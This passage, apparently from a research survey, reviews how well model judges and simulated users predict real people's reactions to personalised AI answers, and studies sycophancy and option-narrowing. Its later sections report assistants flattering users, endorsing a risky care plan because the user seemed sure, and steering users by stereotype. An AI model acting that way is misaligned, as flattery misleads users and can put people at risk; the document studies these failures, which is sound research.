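The reported judges had the most trouble recognising when an answer gave a mild preference too much weight. In one scenario, a user with severe social anxiety urgently needs a dermatologist. She needs private, one-to-one appointments and has once added that she prefers female practitioners "if possible", but the faulty answer makes the practitioner's sex its main concern. The judges recognised between 11% and 43% of errors of this kind, compared with 63% to 91% of errors in which an answer invented a preference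 from loosely related evidence.

Different instructions mostly changed how readily the judges found fault. Asking them to list the evidence first made them catch more errors but also reject more right answers. Asking them to fill in a table of what applied usually had the opposite effect.

Showing the judges both answers side by side helped far more, and they picked the right one 89.0% of the time. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, the right one got the higher score in only 63.0% of pairs. Nearly all the other pairs were ties, and the faulty answer scored higher in about 1%. The judges often failed to notice a problem without a better answer beside it, so a developer who only wants to choose between two systems may get better verdicts from direct comparison. The 89% figure is probably optimistic for that purpose, because the paired answers were alike in most other respects,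 while real systems' answers differ in many ways at once.

The designers of this benchmark decided what counted as right for its invented users. To check their decisions, they asked the two students to say how each piece of information should affect the answer, without showing them what the designers had chosen. The students agreed exactly with each other in 70.0% of cases. After they discussed their disagreements, their answers matched the designers' in 86.3%. The designers' decisions are therefore reasonable, but in some cases another sensible person would have chosen differently, and the user might too.

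### From real conversations to personalised answers

Invented conversations are also tidier than real ones because their writers deliberately include the evidence. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang and colleagues used real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection to examine three stages of personalisation: extracting a user's attributes from past conversations, selecting those relevant to a new request, and writing an answer that uses them.

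Three annotators from Prolific judged all three stages. The researchers could not ask the users themselves, because WildChat identifies people only by a hashed IP address. The requests in the second and third stages came from another dataset, so the users whose attributes the model used had never made those requests. The annotators knew the users only from chat logs and lists of attributes.

In the first stage, Llama 3.3 70B extracted 1,983 attributes from the conversations of 47 WildChat users and 30 invented users from other benchmarks. The annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the attributes from real conversations. More than half of the doubtful attributes were overgeneralisations, such as deciding that someone "is learning French" after one request for a translation. In other cases, the model mistook details of the task for facts about the user, such as when it credited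 a user with the five years of marketing experience of a fictional job applicant in a cover letter.

This problem was fairly easy to reduce. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the annotators' verdicts, used it to flag doubtful attributes, and had the original model revise them. In a test on 250 attributes, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to above 90%.

The second stage was more like the decisions in PersEvalBench. Each annotator thought that about 20% of the attributes should affect the answer to a given request, whereas the five models selected 40% to 60%. Chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.43 between two annotators, 0.60 between two models and 0.30 between a model and an annotator. A developer who checked one model's selections against another's would find them consistent, even though both selected far more attributes than the annotators did.

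Annotators judged, by majority vote, that about 82% of the attributes in the final test were irrelevant. A system that ignored every attribute would therefore have been about 82% accurate, while the five models' accuracy ranged from 53% to 72%. Because such a system would never personalise anything, the researchers also looked at precision (the share of selected attributes that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant attributes that the system selects).

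Training helped here too, when Zhang and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen3-4B, for matching the majority vote. Precision rose from 27% to 61%, although recall fell from 94% to 67%. For example, when a user asked about the difference between a mode and a scale in music, the model judged before training that the answer should take the user's creativity into account, but after training it judged that the answer to a factual question should stay the same.

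### When personalised answers are no better

For the third stage, Zhang and colleagues gave five models only the attributes that the annotators had found relevant. Mistakes from the earlier stages could not affect the results, so the models had an easier task than a deployed assistant would. The annotators then compared each personalised answer with a generic one, giving a separate rating for each attribute on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the generic answer) to 5 (strong preference for the personalised one), with 3 as neutral.

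The personalised answers were no better than the generic ones in 54.6% of cases, meaning that their average rating was 3 or less. The same five models, acting as judges, gave higher ratings than people did.

| Judge | Average rating | Rank correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
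| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

Llama 3.3 70B's ranking of the answers was the closest to people's, but it overrated personalisation by far the most. Such a judge could be somewhat useful for ranking answers and still mislead a developer about whether personalising them was worthwhile. Open-weight judges rated answers higher when they explicitly mentioned the user, which explains some of the overrating, but GPT-5.4 did not do this and still rated the answers higher than people did.

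Two annotators' ratings correlated at only 0.33 on average. This disagreement limits how well any judge could do, though averaging three people's ratings removes some of the noise. By a standard formula for the reliability of averages, a judge that perfectly captured what the annotators had in common would correlate at about 0.77 with their average rating. The best model's correlation was about half that. Reward models trained on the ratings reached only about 0.3, so the approach that had worked for the first two stages did not work for the third.

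The 54.6% figure includes answers that the annotators found only as good as the generic ones, and the three annotators were outsiders, not the users themselves. A user might value a small adjustment that seems pointless to an outsider, or be irritated by one that an outsider finds thoughtful. Zhang and colleagues write that the user should ideally be the judge.

### What users noticed in their own results

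*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* reports a study that asked users about MyScholarQA, a tool that helps scientists search the literature. The tool reads papers that a researcher has chosen and writes a profile of that researcher's knowledge, style and positions. When the researcher asks a question, it proposes actions, such as adding a section on a particular method. It then writes a report, carrying out the actions the researcher approves.

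The team first tested it in the usual way, with simulated users built from real authors' papers and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the main judge. The judge found that 97% of the statements in the profiles were consistent with the papers they cited. Given a user's profile, it chose personalised actions over generic ones more than 91% of the time, whichever model had written them. In a comparison with five other systems, the reports came first on three of five measures.

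People's reactions were more mixed. In a pilot with five users, participants liked the personalised and generic actions about equally, approving roughly 60% of each, although all five preferred the personalised reports to generic ones. The team then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each while they used the tool with papers and questions of their own. They were satisfied with 73% of what they rated. Their complaints about the rest revealed nine common kinds of error, none of which the earlier tests had measured:

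- Profiles used technical terms that did not fit the person's field, applied a feature of a few papers to all of their work, presented habits of the whole field as personal traits, or drew false contrasts ("You are X, not Y", when the person was Y).
- Proposed actions were too narrow, or strayed from the question.
- Reports were too vague, had the wrong format, or ignored part of an action the user had approved.

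A judge that checks profiles against papers can miss some errors. It will pass a statement such as "You enumerate contributions", because the researcher's papers do list their contributions. But nearly every paper in the field does the same, so the statement is useless for telling this researcher from any other.

The four model judges did not significantly beat a rule that always gave the more common verdict, even once the team knew what to look for. The team tested one kind of error at a time, using two outputs a user had liked for each one the same user had disliked, so the rule was right about two-thirds of the time. Changing the number of examples in the prompt or removing the definitions of the errors did not help the judges.

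The judges were off-the-shelf models, and one trained on many more users' reactions might do better. Some of the tests also had just over 50 examples, so they could have missed a small advantage. But several complaints depended on information the judges were not given. Some participants rejected accurate statements about parts of their work they no longer cared about, and others turned down actions because they doubted the tool could carry them out.

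Few researchers run user studies to check for such problems. The same team reviewed 31 papers on personalisation from the field's main conference, the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Only two included studies with real end users. More than half used model judges, and only ten of those checked whether the judges were reliable.

Cost is part of the explanation, but user studies don't have to be very expensive. The MyScholarQA team paid $30 to $40 an hour, so 21 interviews of 90 minutes would come to about $950 to $1,260. The larger expense was probably the researchers' own time, since they had to attend the interviews and go through 1,044 ratings.

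### Why some judges agree with people

Other studies report excellent agreement between model judges and people. One of them, *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026), introduces RPEval, a benchmark for testing when assistants should use a remembered preference. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for music to help them sleep, and an assistant that applies the preference will recommend fast tracks.

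GPT-4.1 rated the severity of five kinds of error in the answers, each from 0 to 5. These included ignoring a relevant preference, limiting the answer to what an irrelevant preference suggested, and making impractical suggestions. Two people rated answers using the same guidelines, and their agreement with GPT-4.1 was 0.87 on weighted kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Large disagreements lower the score more than small ones.

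GPT-4.1's instructions seem to explain why this result differs from the judges' failures in PersEvalBench. The prompt included what the user really wanted and whether the answer should ignore the preference, take it into account or follow it strictly, so the judge only had to check the answer against a decision somebody else had made.

Feng and colleagues also had models make that decision themselves, in a multiple-choice test with one preference and one request at a time. GPT-4.1, which had agreed closely with people when it was given the decision, was right only 53% of the time. The other three models ranged from 38% to 66%, while people scored 95%. When the preference was irrelevant, GPT-4.1 recognised this in only 28% of cases, compared with 86% for people. People's scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers had discarded cases where an annotator continued to dispute the official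 answer.

Other cases of good agreement follow this pattern. In *iPrefBench*, the judge that agreed so closely with human annotators used explicit checklists, and a second judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, gave the same verdict on 95.9% of the criteria. Poole and Jahanbakhsh gave their model a definition of each value it scored for relevance. They cite earlier tests of this approach in which the model agreed with the consensus of human annotators more often than individual annotators did.

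Model judges can disagree with people when the question is open-ended. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) studies how people informally test models on their own tasks. Human and model judges compared answers to personalised prompts on qualities such as clarity and fit with the user's workflow. Pairs of models agreed 69% of the time, but a model and a person agreed only 35% of the time, which is no better than chance. Agreement varied widely between pairs of judges, so these averages are imprecise.

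Marta refuses to have cameras in her mother's house, and a model judge should easily notice an answer that recommends an indoor camera. Whether her refusal also covers a video doorbell outside the front door depends on why she objects. If she wants to protect her mother's privacy indoors, the doorbell may be fine, but if she dislikes the idea of watching her mother at all, it isn't. Outsiders with her full history might mostly agree on an interpretation, as the students did in PersEvalBench, but model judges are less reliable at this. Whether Marta is satisfied with the answer also depends on things that may never have come up in her chats, and the model judges in the MyScholarQA study failed to judge users' satisfaction.

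The studies also differ in their models, tasks and measures, so the question may not explain the whole gap. But it affects how to read a validation figure. A kappa of 0.87 is good evidence that a judge can apply a rubric, but it doesn't show whether the rubric is right for the user. The figure also no longer applies if a developer uses the same judge without the official answer.

Models may get better at deciding what applies. Feng and colleagues had assistants reason about why a user had phrased a request in a particular way, using a version of Bayes' rule:

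P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

The first term on the right is how likely a user with a given intent would be to word the request this way. Someone who wanted energetic music at bedtime would probably say so, so not saying so is evidence that they don't want it. The second term is how plausible that intent is for this user. The system ranks the possible intents on each term and chooses the one with the best combined rank. For requests with several remembered preferences, 24% of the resulting answers treated every preference correctly, compared with 7% for the best alternative prompt.

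## Simulated users compared with the people they imitate

A simulated user is a language model told to play a person throughout a conversation. It writes the requests, replies to the assistant, and then rates the result, whereas a model judge only scores answers that already exist. Developers use simulated users because an assistant may need several turns to find out what somebody wants, and recruiting people for thousands of such conversations is expensive. But a simulated user can go wrong in more ways than a judge. If it asks for things the real person would never ask for, even accurate ratings of the answers are of little use.

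### How a test can become circular

Suppose a developer gives a language model a description of Marta and tells it to play her. The simulated Marta opens with a tidy paragraph explaining that she is a nurse, works nights, puts her family first and likes blunt answers, because all of that is in the description. The real Marta would type "mum fell again, what now". The assistant, which may be a version of the same model, sends the simulated Marta a blunt reply that mentions her family, and the simulator gives it a high score because it matches the description. The real Marta took no part in the test, so an assistant could score very well and still be no help to her.

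*RealCompanion* (2026) attributes the problem to the lack of an observable target. There is no record of what Marta would have thought of the reply, so the evaluation relies on the judge's verdict instead.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how misleading it can be to train and score an assistant with simulated users. They trained copies of a small assistant against different simulators and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a general model told to role-play a user, which is the most common method. Training against it raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, as rated by model judges in conversations with the same simulator. Then 283 people used pairs of assistants for writing tasks, such as blog posts and personal statements. They preferred the trained assistant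 to the original only 50.6% of the time, which is no detectable preference despite the 20-point gain.

The researchers fine-tuned another simulator, built from the same model, on messages that real people sent to ChatGPT. People preferred the assistant trained against this simulator to the original assistant 58.1% of the time. The study tested general helpfulness, not personalisation, but developers of personalised assistants often train them against simulated users too.

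The two trained assistants scored 88.5 and 88.7 in conversations with the role-playing simulator, but 72.9 and 82.5 with the fine-tuned one. Tests with the role-playing simulator alone would not have shown which training had worked better. Testing an assistant with simulators it was not trained with is therefore useful, although the one that exposed the problem here was built from real people's messages.

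Developers can also guard against bias in the judge. *CoEval* (2026) describes a system that drops any judge from the same company as the model under test, since judges tend to favour related models. *RealCompanion* uses one model to write all the answers it compares, shuffles them, and adds a measure that needs no judge. These precautions remove particular biases, but they add no information about Marta.

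### PRISM-X: four models and 530 people

Kirk and colleagues ran their blind comparison of four models twice, once with the 530 returning PRISM participants, who came from 52 countries, and once with simulated versions of them. The people had given their original ratings about two years earlier. The four models differed in how they used participants' data:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B, as Meta had released it.
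- The prompted model was a Llama model with information about the participant in its prompt. Some participants got the 8B version and others the 70B version. The prompt contained either demographics alone or demographics, the participant's own statement of what they wanted from an AI, and a summary of their past choices by GPT-4o.
- The pooled model was the generic one after fine-tuning on everyone's PRISM choices.
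- The individual model was fine-tuned on the same choices with P-DPO, which learns a separate code for each user.

Participants held conversations in four domains: anything they liked, something that reflected their values, something controversial in their community, and their emotional wellbeing. The original study did not include emotional wellbeing. In each domain, participants typed an opening message, saw answers from all four models side by side and chose their favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would hypothetically pay for each per week, up to $10.

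| Model | Chosen after first answer | Odds of being ranked first | Rating | Weekly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | 1.7 times generic | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.6 times generic | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.8 times generic | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The last two columns show differences from the generic model. Both fine-tuned models beat it on every measure, including in conversations about emotional wellbeing, and the prompted model did worse.

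Individual tuning added little to pooled tuning. Participants rated the individual model 1.5 points higher, which was statistically significant, but the gap in final rankings was not. When participants ranked one of the two fine-tuned models first, they chose the individual one about 53% of the time. The 62% to 66% that P-DPO achieved with GPT-4o as the judge therefore probably overstates how often real users would prefer individual tuning, although the two tests used different models and prompts.

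Some of the other differences came from the length of the answers. The fine-tuned models' first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the pooled model lost much of its advantage over the generic one, and the prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant. The fine-tuned models were also about half a point more sycophantic on a ten-point scale.

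The result for prompting depends on what the prompt contained. Models given only demographics averaged a rating of 52, while those given the fuller description averaged 59, which must have been roughly the generic model's average too. Kirk and colleagues used small open models and did not optimise the prompts, so the experiment is weak evidence about assistants such as ChatGPT, which use much stronger models.

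### Why individual tuning added so little

One possible explanation is that people's preferences had changed in two years. The share of participants who used language models daily did rise, from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% in 2025. But when Kirk and colleagues showed participants their old statements of how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. Just under half made edits when invited to, mostly small ones. People may agree too readily with something they once wrote, and someone who still wants honest answers, for example, might now choose differently between two particular answers. Even so, a large change in preferences seems unlikely.

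There may also have been too little training data per person. PRISM contains an average of about five conversations and 46 ratings per person. From these, the method learned ten weights for each user, which determined how to combine ten blocks of numbers shared by all users. That may be enough to capture a preference for warmth or detail, but probably not how someone weighs independence against family duty.

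The models also had little room to differ, because all four started from small Llama models and their instructions limited answers to around 50 words. A stronger model writing longer answers might make more use of the same information about a user.

Finally, users may agree about a lot. Most people prefer a specific answer to a vague one, and a pooled model can learn this from anyone's data. A pooled model can also adapt to the kind of question, so Kirk and colleagues suggest it may already have suited participants who returned to the subjects they had discussed two years earlier.

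The experiment can't separate the last three explanations. It also lacked a control in which people tried a model tuned for somebody else. The results show a small advantage for this method with this amount of data, but they don't set an upper limit on what personalisation can achieve.

### GPT-4o in the participants' place

Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics, their description of their values and their statement of what they wanted from an AI. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it received the same instructions as the participant, held its own conversations with all four models and ranked them.

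The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau. Four models form six pairs, and tau is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by six. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. To measure how consistent people were with themselves, the researchers turned each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person had given directly.

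| Compared with the person's ranking | Same favourite | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| Random ranking | 25% | 0 |

People gave both judgements in one sitting, so they might be less consistent over a longer period. But the gap is too wide to be mostly noise in people's judgements. A tau of 0.11 means GPT-4o put only about 56% of pairs in the same order as the person it was imitating. Giving it the person's real opening message did not help.

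The simulated users did much better on the models' overall standing. The researchers estimated each model's strength from all the rankings together, and the estimates from simulated and real users correlated at 0.98 and 0.99. These figures are less impressive than they look, since each rests on only four models. The version of the simulation that held its own conversations put the models in the same order as real users did. The version that read people's conversations wrongly put the pooled model above the individual one, which is the comparison that matters most for personalisation.

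### Right about the models, wrong about the people

A simulator can get the overall ranking right without using any information about individuals. For example, if 1,000 people have favourites in roughly the proportions found in PRISM-X, a simulator could match the ranking by assigning each person a favourite at random in those same proportions.

| Model | People whose favourite it is | Times the simulator picks it | Correct picks |
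|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 320 | 320 | 102 |
| Pooled | 280 | 280 | 78 |
| Generic | 220 | 220 | 48 |
| Prompted | 180 | 180 | 32 |

The simulator picks the individual model for 32% of people regardless of what they prefer, so it is correct for 32% of the 320 people who prefer that model. The other rows are calculated the same way. The simulator's totals match the real ones exactly, but it is wrong about roughly 740 of the 1,000 people.

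The simulated users got the overall ranking nearly right despite a severe position bias. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model listed first as the best in 44.9% of trials and the model listed last as the best in only 7.2%. Real people chose the model in each position close to 25% of the time. Because the researchers had shuffled the order, the bias distorted many individual judgements but largely cancelled out in the totals.

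As with a personalised judge, a simulator's errors make the difference between two models look smaller even when they favour neither model. If a simulator is right 56% of the time, a 53% preference for the individual model over the pooled one would appear as about 50.4%, so a bias of half a percentage point towards the pooled model would be enough to reverse the result.

Simulated users' average answers can also differ from those of the people they imitate. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a test of simulations built from detailed records of real people, whose average answers differed significantly from the simulations' on 105 of 164 outcomes. On new kinds of question, the simulations scored 0.748 for individual accuracy, compared with 0.746 for simulations given only demographics and 0.629 for random answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a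 low average error in predicting personality scores can come from guessing values typical of the population.

### Conversations that people would not have

In PRISM-X, the simulated users also talked about different topics from the real people, favouring familiar policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Only real people raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, or recent news that was not in GPT-4o's training data. Messages from different simulated users were also much more alike than messages from different people, especially in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where people varied most.

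Simulated users wrote in a polished style and repeated details from their descriptions. GPT-5.4 rated how natural the writing was on a ten-point scale, giving simulated users an average of 2.3 and people 7.3. This difference affected the assistants, which gave simulated users more specific and more opinionated answers. When a real user became more flattering, the assistant tended to become slightly more flattering in reply, but when a simulated user did, it tended to become less flattering. Developers who test assistants with these simulators could therefore miss flattery that builds up over a conversation.

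The problem extends to models newer than GPT-4o. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer service tasks. It scored similarity to people from 0 to 100, using measures of behaviour, task success and ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. Simulators were generally too polite and too ready to supply every detail at once. The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulators. GPT-5.1 rated the quality of the conversations more generously than people did, but was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded.

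Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an assistant's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A developer who relied on simulated users could therefore miss problems that mostly affect people whom the default model may already serve badly.

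How users respond to disagreement also matters for personalisation to values. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares users' next messages in real conversations with the messages simulators wrote from the same point. When an assistant challenged a position the user had stated, the amount of pushback changed far less in the main GPT simulator than in real users, and the simulator tended to repeat its request instead. Another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to real users, and a prompt that limited the main simulator's knowledge also helped.

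### Attempts to build better simulators

Telling a model to behave more like a person may not be enough. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their own findings, some of the simulator's habits became more realistic, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a test of 50 tasks.

Another approach is to train simulators on what real people have written. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HUMANLM*, argue that imitating someone's wording captures habits such as frequent emojis but can express the opposite of their opinion. Their system, HumanLM, learns to describe a person's state of mind: their beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and way of communicating. During training, a model judge scores how consistent each description is with what the person wrote, and reinforcement learning favours descriptions with high scores. The simulator reasons about these states before writing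 a response.

On a benchmark with 26,000 real users, HumanLM scored on average 16.3% higher than the best alternative on each dataset. Absolute scores were low, averaging 13.2 out of 100 for HumanLM and 10.4 for the next best method. Wu and colleagues also had 111 people write a response to a Reddit post and then compare it with three simulated ones. HumanLM's response was the most similar to the person's own in 41.4% of cases, against 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two. The paper gives both 55.9% and 68.6% as the share of participants who found HumanLM's response mostly similar or nearly identical to theirs.

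This is progress, but it doesn't show that HumanLM can predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In Zhou and colleagues' customer service test, HumanLM-opinion scored 46.9, the lowest in their main comparison. They attribute this to weakness at following complex role-playing instructions. Training on a judge's scores also brings back some of the circularity. Wu and colleagues used different models as judges in training and testing, which helps. However, *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) cites evidence that training on a judge's scores can make a simulator assign lower probability to what people actually wrote.

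*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes a method that rewards a simulator for responses that are hard to tell from the real user's. This method produced more human-like responses than training the simulator for similarity to the user's responses. However, a simulator could sound exactly like a user and still choose an answer that the user would not.

Suh and colleagues' results suggest that real data matters more than a larger model. A larger role-playing simulator did not produce a significantly better assistant, but a larger simulator fine-tuned on real messages did. But such fine-tuning doesn't make a simulator good at everything. UserLM-8B, which other researchers trained on real users' messages, scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index.

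### Where simulation is still useful

Simulated users can still help developers find faults before anyone uses a system, repeat a conversation under controlled conditions, and discard designs that are clearly worse. They can also supply training data. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,000 people's daily routines to teach an assistant when to offer help and how much to do without asking. The assistant then adapted to each user's feedback. The researchers treated their simulated tests as evidence of how the method behaved, not of whether it benefited users. They also ran a separate study with 34 people, who preferred the personalised responses more often.

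Kirk and colleagues recommend that anyone simulating preferences shuffle the order of the answers, start some conversations from current news, and match the simulators' style to that of real people. They are especially concerned about mental health, where misrepresenting users could cause them serious harm.

Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing systems broadly in simulation, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. This would catch a large error, but detecting small differences requires many more people. A study would need about 2,200 independent human comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a 53 to 47 preference like the one between the two fine-tuned models in PRISM-X.

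## When adapting to the user becomes flattery or narrows the answer

People may like an answer because it agrees with them, so even a study with enough real users can reward sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user where an accurate or balanced answer would not. Personalised assistants are especially prone to sycophancy because they have information about what each user would like to hear.

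### Reflecting values without flattery

Suppose a clinic offers Marta a daytime job at lower pay. An assistant with her value profile might recommend it because she could be with her mother at night and would have more control over her week. A user who put achievement first might get the opposite recommendation on the same facts. Neither answer is sycophantic, because the right choice depends on what each person cares about. But suppose Marta also believes her mother should stay in a chair all day to avoid another fall. Inactivity weakens the muscles that keep people steady, so an assistant that endorsed the plan because Marta seemed sure of it would be flattering her and putting her mother at greater risk of falling.

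An assistant can also change its tone without changing its judgment. Jonas, who likes reassurance, sells his father's car without asking and wants to know whether that was wrong. The assistant can acknowledge how frightened Jonas was and still say that he should have talked to his father first. If Jonas's preference for reassurance leads the assistant to say he did nothing wrong, the assistant is being sycophantic.

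In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that an answer is sycophantic when it meets three conditions: the user expresses a belief, a preference or a view of themselves; the answer shifts towards it; and the shift makes the answer less sound, for example by leaving a premise unexamined or omitting a relevant alternative. Warmth and agreement alone don't meet the third condition, and an answer can be sycophantic without containing a false statement.

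The rule helps with the residency dilemma in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study. Recommending the residency reflected the user's values, but playing down the trouble of finding cover for the neighbours made the choice look easier than it was.

### Where the line is disputed

People can disagree about whether an answer has become less sound, especially when the question has no factual answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses separate labels, besides true and false, for claims that experts contest, claims based on faith or moral values, and personal experiences that nobody else can check. Its grader doesn't require evidence for someone's religious beliefs, but the labels alone don't determine how far an assistant should question such beliefs.

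*OP-Bench* (2026) defines value-level sycophancy as taking the user's side in moral or social dilemmas whatever the circumstances. An assistant steered by a value profile could do this. If Marta argues with her brother about who should look after their mother, her profile describes how she weighs family against independence, but not what her brother wants, and it can't settle whether she has treated him fairly.

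A user's priorities should shape an answer about what to do with their own life, but should have much less influence on an answer about what is true or whether the user wronged somebody. Many questions involve both, so a good answer to Marta might use her values to suggest what she could offer her brother, but not to decide who was right.

### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether information about real users makes models more agreeable. Thirty-eight students at US colleges used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of everyday conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Each account ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?"

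An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o made this judgement, agreeing with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. The table shows how often each model gave sycophantic answers without context, and the change in percentage points when it received a participant's chats or a memory profile summarising them.

| Model | No context | With the chats | With a memory profile |
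|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the chats it summarised. Jain and colleagues suspect that the accompanying instruction to personalise mattered more than the profile's contents. Synthetic conversations unrelated to the user also raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini and Llama. Much of the increase therefore seems to reflect general agreeableness rather than adaptation to a particular person's values.

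The researchers also tested whether political explanations moved towards the user's views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each described policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without a participant's chats. Participants rated how closely each description reflected their own politics on a four-point scale. On average, adding the chats made no significant difference to these ratings. Ratings rose only where a model could infer the participant's politics, and they rose by a quarter to half a point when the inference was very accurate.

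Jain and colleagues accept that some mirroring of a user's perspective may help in personal advice, but consider it inappropriate in political discussion. Each prompt was a request for "one policy" on a topic and did not mention the user's views. Someone who saw only the tailored answer might think the policy was a neutral example.

A larger test found a smaller average effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages from a set of 3,298, each designed to draw inappropriate agreement. Putting a matching user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A conversation with a different invented user also raised it, while long analytical text with nothing personal in it lowered it slightly. Jain and colleagues found a different effect when they used unrelated conversations, so the kind of extra text may matter.

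Bhattacharjee and colleagues also looked for a cause of flattery in three large collections of human choices between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, and the difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. This weakens the common explanation that models flatter users because human raters reward flattery, although training could still amplify a weak preference.

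### Irrelevant details and missing options

Giving a model information about the user can have side effects other than flattery. Wang and colleagues built a test, PRISK, that measures flattery, irrelevant personal references and narrowed options. They tested thirteen models under four conditions: with no user information, with a profile, with retrieved memories of earlier conversations, and with both. The profile listed ten attributes, including age, profession, health and a stated preference. The table gives average scores from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean less of the side effect.

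| Measure | No information | Profile | Memories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal references | 99.9 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |
| Including useful options | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

One form of over-personalisation is referring to a user's profile when it is irrelevant. When a retired police officer asked what GDP measures, Claude Haiku 4.5 defined it correctly and then compared it to crime statistics. Such additions may be harmless, but including a user profile also lowered accuracy on standard knowledge and reasoning questions by up to 4.3 percentage points. With a profile, models' scores for avoiding irrelevant references ranged from 10.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 97.3 for GPT-5.4 mini.

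To measure narrowing, Wang and colleagues pooled the options that a model suggested to 50 different invented users who asked the same question. A language model then marked which of these options would be useful to each user. The main score is the share of those useful options that an answer includes:

useful-item recall = useful options in the answer / all options useful to this user

Suppose Marta asks how to earn some extra money. The pool contains 20 options, and 12 of them would be useful to her.

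| | Generic answer | Personalised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Options named | 10 | 5 |
| Useful options named | 8 | 5 |
| Useful-item recall | 8/12 = 67% | 5/12 = 42% |
| Share of the named options that are useful | 80% | 100% |

The personalised answer scores worse, although everything in it is useful to Marta. If the five options are the best ones for her and the rest clash with her night shifts, the shorter list is better advice. The measure counts all useful options equally and does not penalise useless ones. People who rated the answers found the shorter lists almost as useful, giving those based on a profile an average of 4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.6 for the generic ones.

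But a shorter list isn't always better targeted. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, the personalised answer covered 12 options and the generic one covered 19. Only seven of the 12 were useful to that user, who could have used 16. Models may also leave options out because of stereotypes. On a question about side income, they steered young users towards online surveys and small digital tasks, women towards crafts, and people in poor health away from consulting. This analysis covered one question with dozens of options and several user attributes, so some of the differences may be due to chance. But a user who sees only the shorter list can't tell whether the model left out consulting because it was unsuitable or because of a stereotype.

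Narrowing the options is easiest to defend when a known fact rules out the others, or when the user has asked for a single recommendation. It is harder to defend when the user is still exploring, particularly if the model is relying on a guess about them. An assistant could reduce the problem by saying what it left out and why. Marta could then correct the assistant if her shifts had changed.

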